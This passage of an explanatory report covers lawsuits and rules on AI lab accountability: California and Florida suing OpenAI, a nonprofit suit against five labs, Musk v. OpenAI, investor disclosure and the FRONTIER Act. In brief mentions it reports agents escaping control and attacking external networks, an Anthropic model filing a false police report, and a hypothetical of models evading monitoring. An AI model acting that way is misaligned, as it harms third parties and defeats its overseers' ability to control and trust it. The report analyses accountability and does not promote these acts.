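Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two named defendants $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if a court counted each misleading statement,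 or each person who received one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, in a case where the trial judge had counted individual communications as violations.

No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI could argue that its statements were reasonable when it made them, or that an attack that lasted a few days and has ended isn't a nuisance. Pusateri has so far stressed that every major lab has the same problem, which may be true but wouldn't make a misleading statement accurate.

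### Why the state relied on older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, even though the case concerns a frontier lab's safety testing. The most likely reason is that SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, which gives the attorney general no clear way to get what he mainly wants, an order that changes how OpenAI tests its models. The state's emergency office had also said publicly that the attack wasn't reportable.

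SB 53 bans misleading statements only when they concern catastrophic risk or a lab's own framework, and it excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. But under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that the public was likely to be misled, whatever the company intended. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* stresses that legislators intentionally wrote this older law broadly.

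SB 53 could still matter in this case. Its duties add to those in other laws, and the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over "unlawful" practices, including violations of other statutes. If the policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were in its published safety framework, the same conduct would violate both laws. SB 53's penalties are small, but the framework could then be useful evidence, because prosecutors could compare the promises a lab has to publish with its conduct.

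So far, SB 53 seems better suited to making labs write things down than to punishing them for what their models do. It is too early to call the law a failure, because it is less than a year old and a lab that published no framework at all would be much easier to penalize under it.

The broader laws are less predictable. California's courts accepted a nuisance claim against companies that promoted lead paint, but in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected one that local governments brought against opioid manufacturers. Nobody can be confident how a judge will apply nuisance law to AI agents.

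### Florida's suit and the nonprofits' suit

Other plaintiffs want different things from the labs, and most of their claims are also undecided.

| Case | Main theory | Remedy sought | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Misleading safety claims and dangerous testing | Changes to testing, penalties, surrender of profits | No ruling on either claim |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | ChatGPT is dangerous, especially for children, and OpenAI misled users about it | Penalties, damages, limits on collecting children's data | No reported ruling on the claims |
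| Four nonprofits v. five AI companies | Building models nobody can control is an unfair business practice | An order stopping the conduct | No reported ruling on the claim |
| Tumbler Ridge victims and others v. OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI should have warned police about a user | Compensation | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case |
| Musk v. OpenAI | OpenAI betrayed its nonprofit mission | Financial and structural remedies | A jury found that Musk had sued too late |

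Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. It filed in Highlands County on June 1, 2026, against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that four of the ten claims allege deceptive or unfair practices. The others include negligence, fraud and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that minors have become addicted to a tool that feigns compassion to collect their data. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users.

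Two of Florida's claims treat ChatGPT as a defective product. If a court agreed, the state might only need to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous, not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI has already argued in another case that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a static, tangible product. None of the Florida claims depends on what OpenAI's unreleased models do, so outsiders are unlikely to learn much about those models from the case.

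The nonprofits' suit, filed on November 12, is much broader, accusing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of unfair competition. The plaintiffs include the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the consumer group Public Citizen. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway. It cites incidents at more than one lab, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to Philadelphia's police.

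Much of the lawsuit's evidence comes from the defendants' own warnings. It quotes Altman calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Such quotes are an efficient way to show that a company knew of a danger. But if the lawsuit succeeded, lawyers at every lab would have a good reason to advise executives to say less in public.

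The nonprofits may have trouble getting that far. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that diverting staff time to respond to a harmful practice can count as a loss. Even if the nonprofits meet this requirement, a judge would have to be willing to stop a whole industry's work, and may well think legislators should make that decision.

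### Musk v. OpenAI and what reaches the public

Lawsuits can also force out documents, whatever the verdict. This happens in stages:

1. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process known as *discovery*.
2. The judge usually approves an order that lets the parties mark documents as confidential, so the other side can read them but the public can't.
3. A document generally becomes public when somebody files it with the court or uses it at trial, unless the judge seals it.

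Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and others in federal court in 2024. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) made at least 16 claims, ranging from antitrust to unfair competition, and also named Microsoft as a defendant. The case made public material that OpenAI would almost certainly never have published voluntarily, including early emails among its founders about money and control, testimony from Ilya Sutskever about the memo that led to Altman's brief removal, and private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

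In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had waited too long to sue, ArcaMax reported. It therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had deceived him or abandoned its mission, and the verdict made it easier for the company to list its shares. But the documents stayed public, and soon afterward a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI cited the case in a letter to Bonta.

Discovery has drawbacks as a way to inform the public. Musk is a competitor who can afford years of litigation, but most people with a complaint about a lab can't. Discovery also let OpenAI demand documents from nonprofit critics. Because the material reflected the parties' dispute, it revealed a lot about who wanted to control OpenAI and very little about how its models behaved in tests. California's case could reveal much more about testing. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery there might produce a fuller account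 of what happened in July. Myrow cautions that this won't happen if the case settles before trial.

The dispute over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, shows how a company can try to keep evidence sealed. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it didn't tell the police because it concluded that the case didn't meet its threshold. The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits say two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

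OpenAI asked the judge to keep the account's full history sealed, arguing that publication could harm the police investigation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia's government and the local school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed redacting only the sensitive parts. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, wants the records opened. The judge will hear that request on December 17, along with OpenAI's motion to move the case to Canada.

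### What Anthropic must tell investors

Outsiders learned from Anthropic's listing documents that its trustees can't dismiss its chief executive, and how much its employees' options were worth. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business, finances, owners, legal disputes and main risks. It must then file regular reports and announce certain important events within four business days.

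In the risk section of a November 10 amendment, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The nonprofits quoted this warning in their complaint two days later. Companies write such warnings largely to protect themselves, since investors who were told about a danger can't easily claim that the company hid it. This warning also gave other plaintiffs evidence that Anthropic knew how dangerous its work might be.

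Investors are entitled to much less information than the public might want. A listed company has no general duty to immediately disclose every *material* fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a company's silence unless that silence made a statement misleading.

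A general warning about a risk can mislead investors if what it warns about has already happened. Alphabet's investors sued because the company told them its risks hadn't materially changed after Google had found a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. The same court allowed a similar suit against Facebook, which had warned that its users' data might be misused when it already had been.

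Suppose the engineer with the logging fault works at Anthropic, and the company's next annual report warns that models "could" evade monitoring. After the Alphabet case, its lawyers should worry about the word "could". But a 3 percent fault in one internal model may not matter to investors, and if it doesn't, Anthropic can leave it out, because a danger to the public becomes a securities problem only when it also threatens the share price.

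The rule on hacking incidents has a similar gap. Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data. If a listed lab's agents broke into someone else's network without harming the lab's own systems, the rule might not apply.

### The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over state law

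The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but federal agencies have started to examine the labs. After the Hugging Face attack, the Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide investigation that could take years, and 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, could change this. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it in November to expand safety incident reporting. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

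The main difficulty with the federal proposals may be how they treat state laws. Trahan's version would set a national minimum, overriding only state laws that are less strict. A law that overrode all state rules on frontier AI would also stop states from demanding more, and if it were weak, the public would have less protection than SB 53 provides now.

Supporters of a single federal law argue that a model trained in one state affects all the others. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, still thinks the federal government should regulate AI and doesn't regret opposing SB 1047. Arnold and Llerena, who support stronger state reporting requirements, agree that states often lack the expertise and authority to handle threats to national security. They also agree that some state laws make it hard to share information about internal models with the federal officials who could use it.

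Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard, so the usual complaint about conflicting state rules is less persuasive here. New York's rule-making office might eventually make the laws diverge, but a federal minimum wouldn't prevent that. California's SB 53 also lets the state's emergency office accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so a lab wouldn't necessarily have to report everything twice.

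Bonta has opposed several federal attempts to block state regulation of AI, and has joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI models. His case against OpenAI would probably survive a federal law that replaced only state rules written for AI, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business in California. A federal law that also shielded labs from general consumer law would threaten the case much more.
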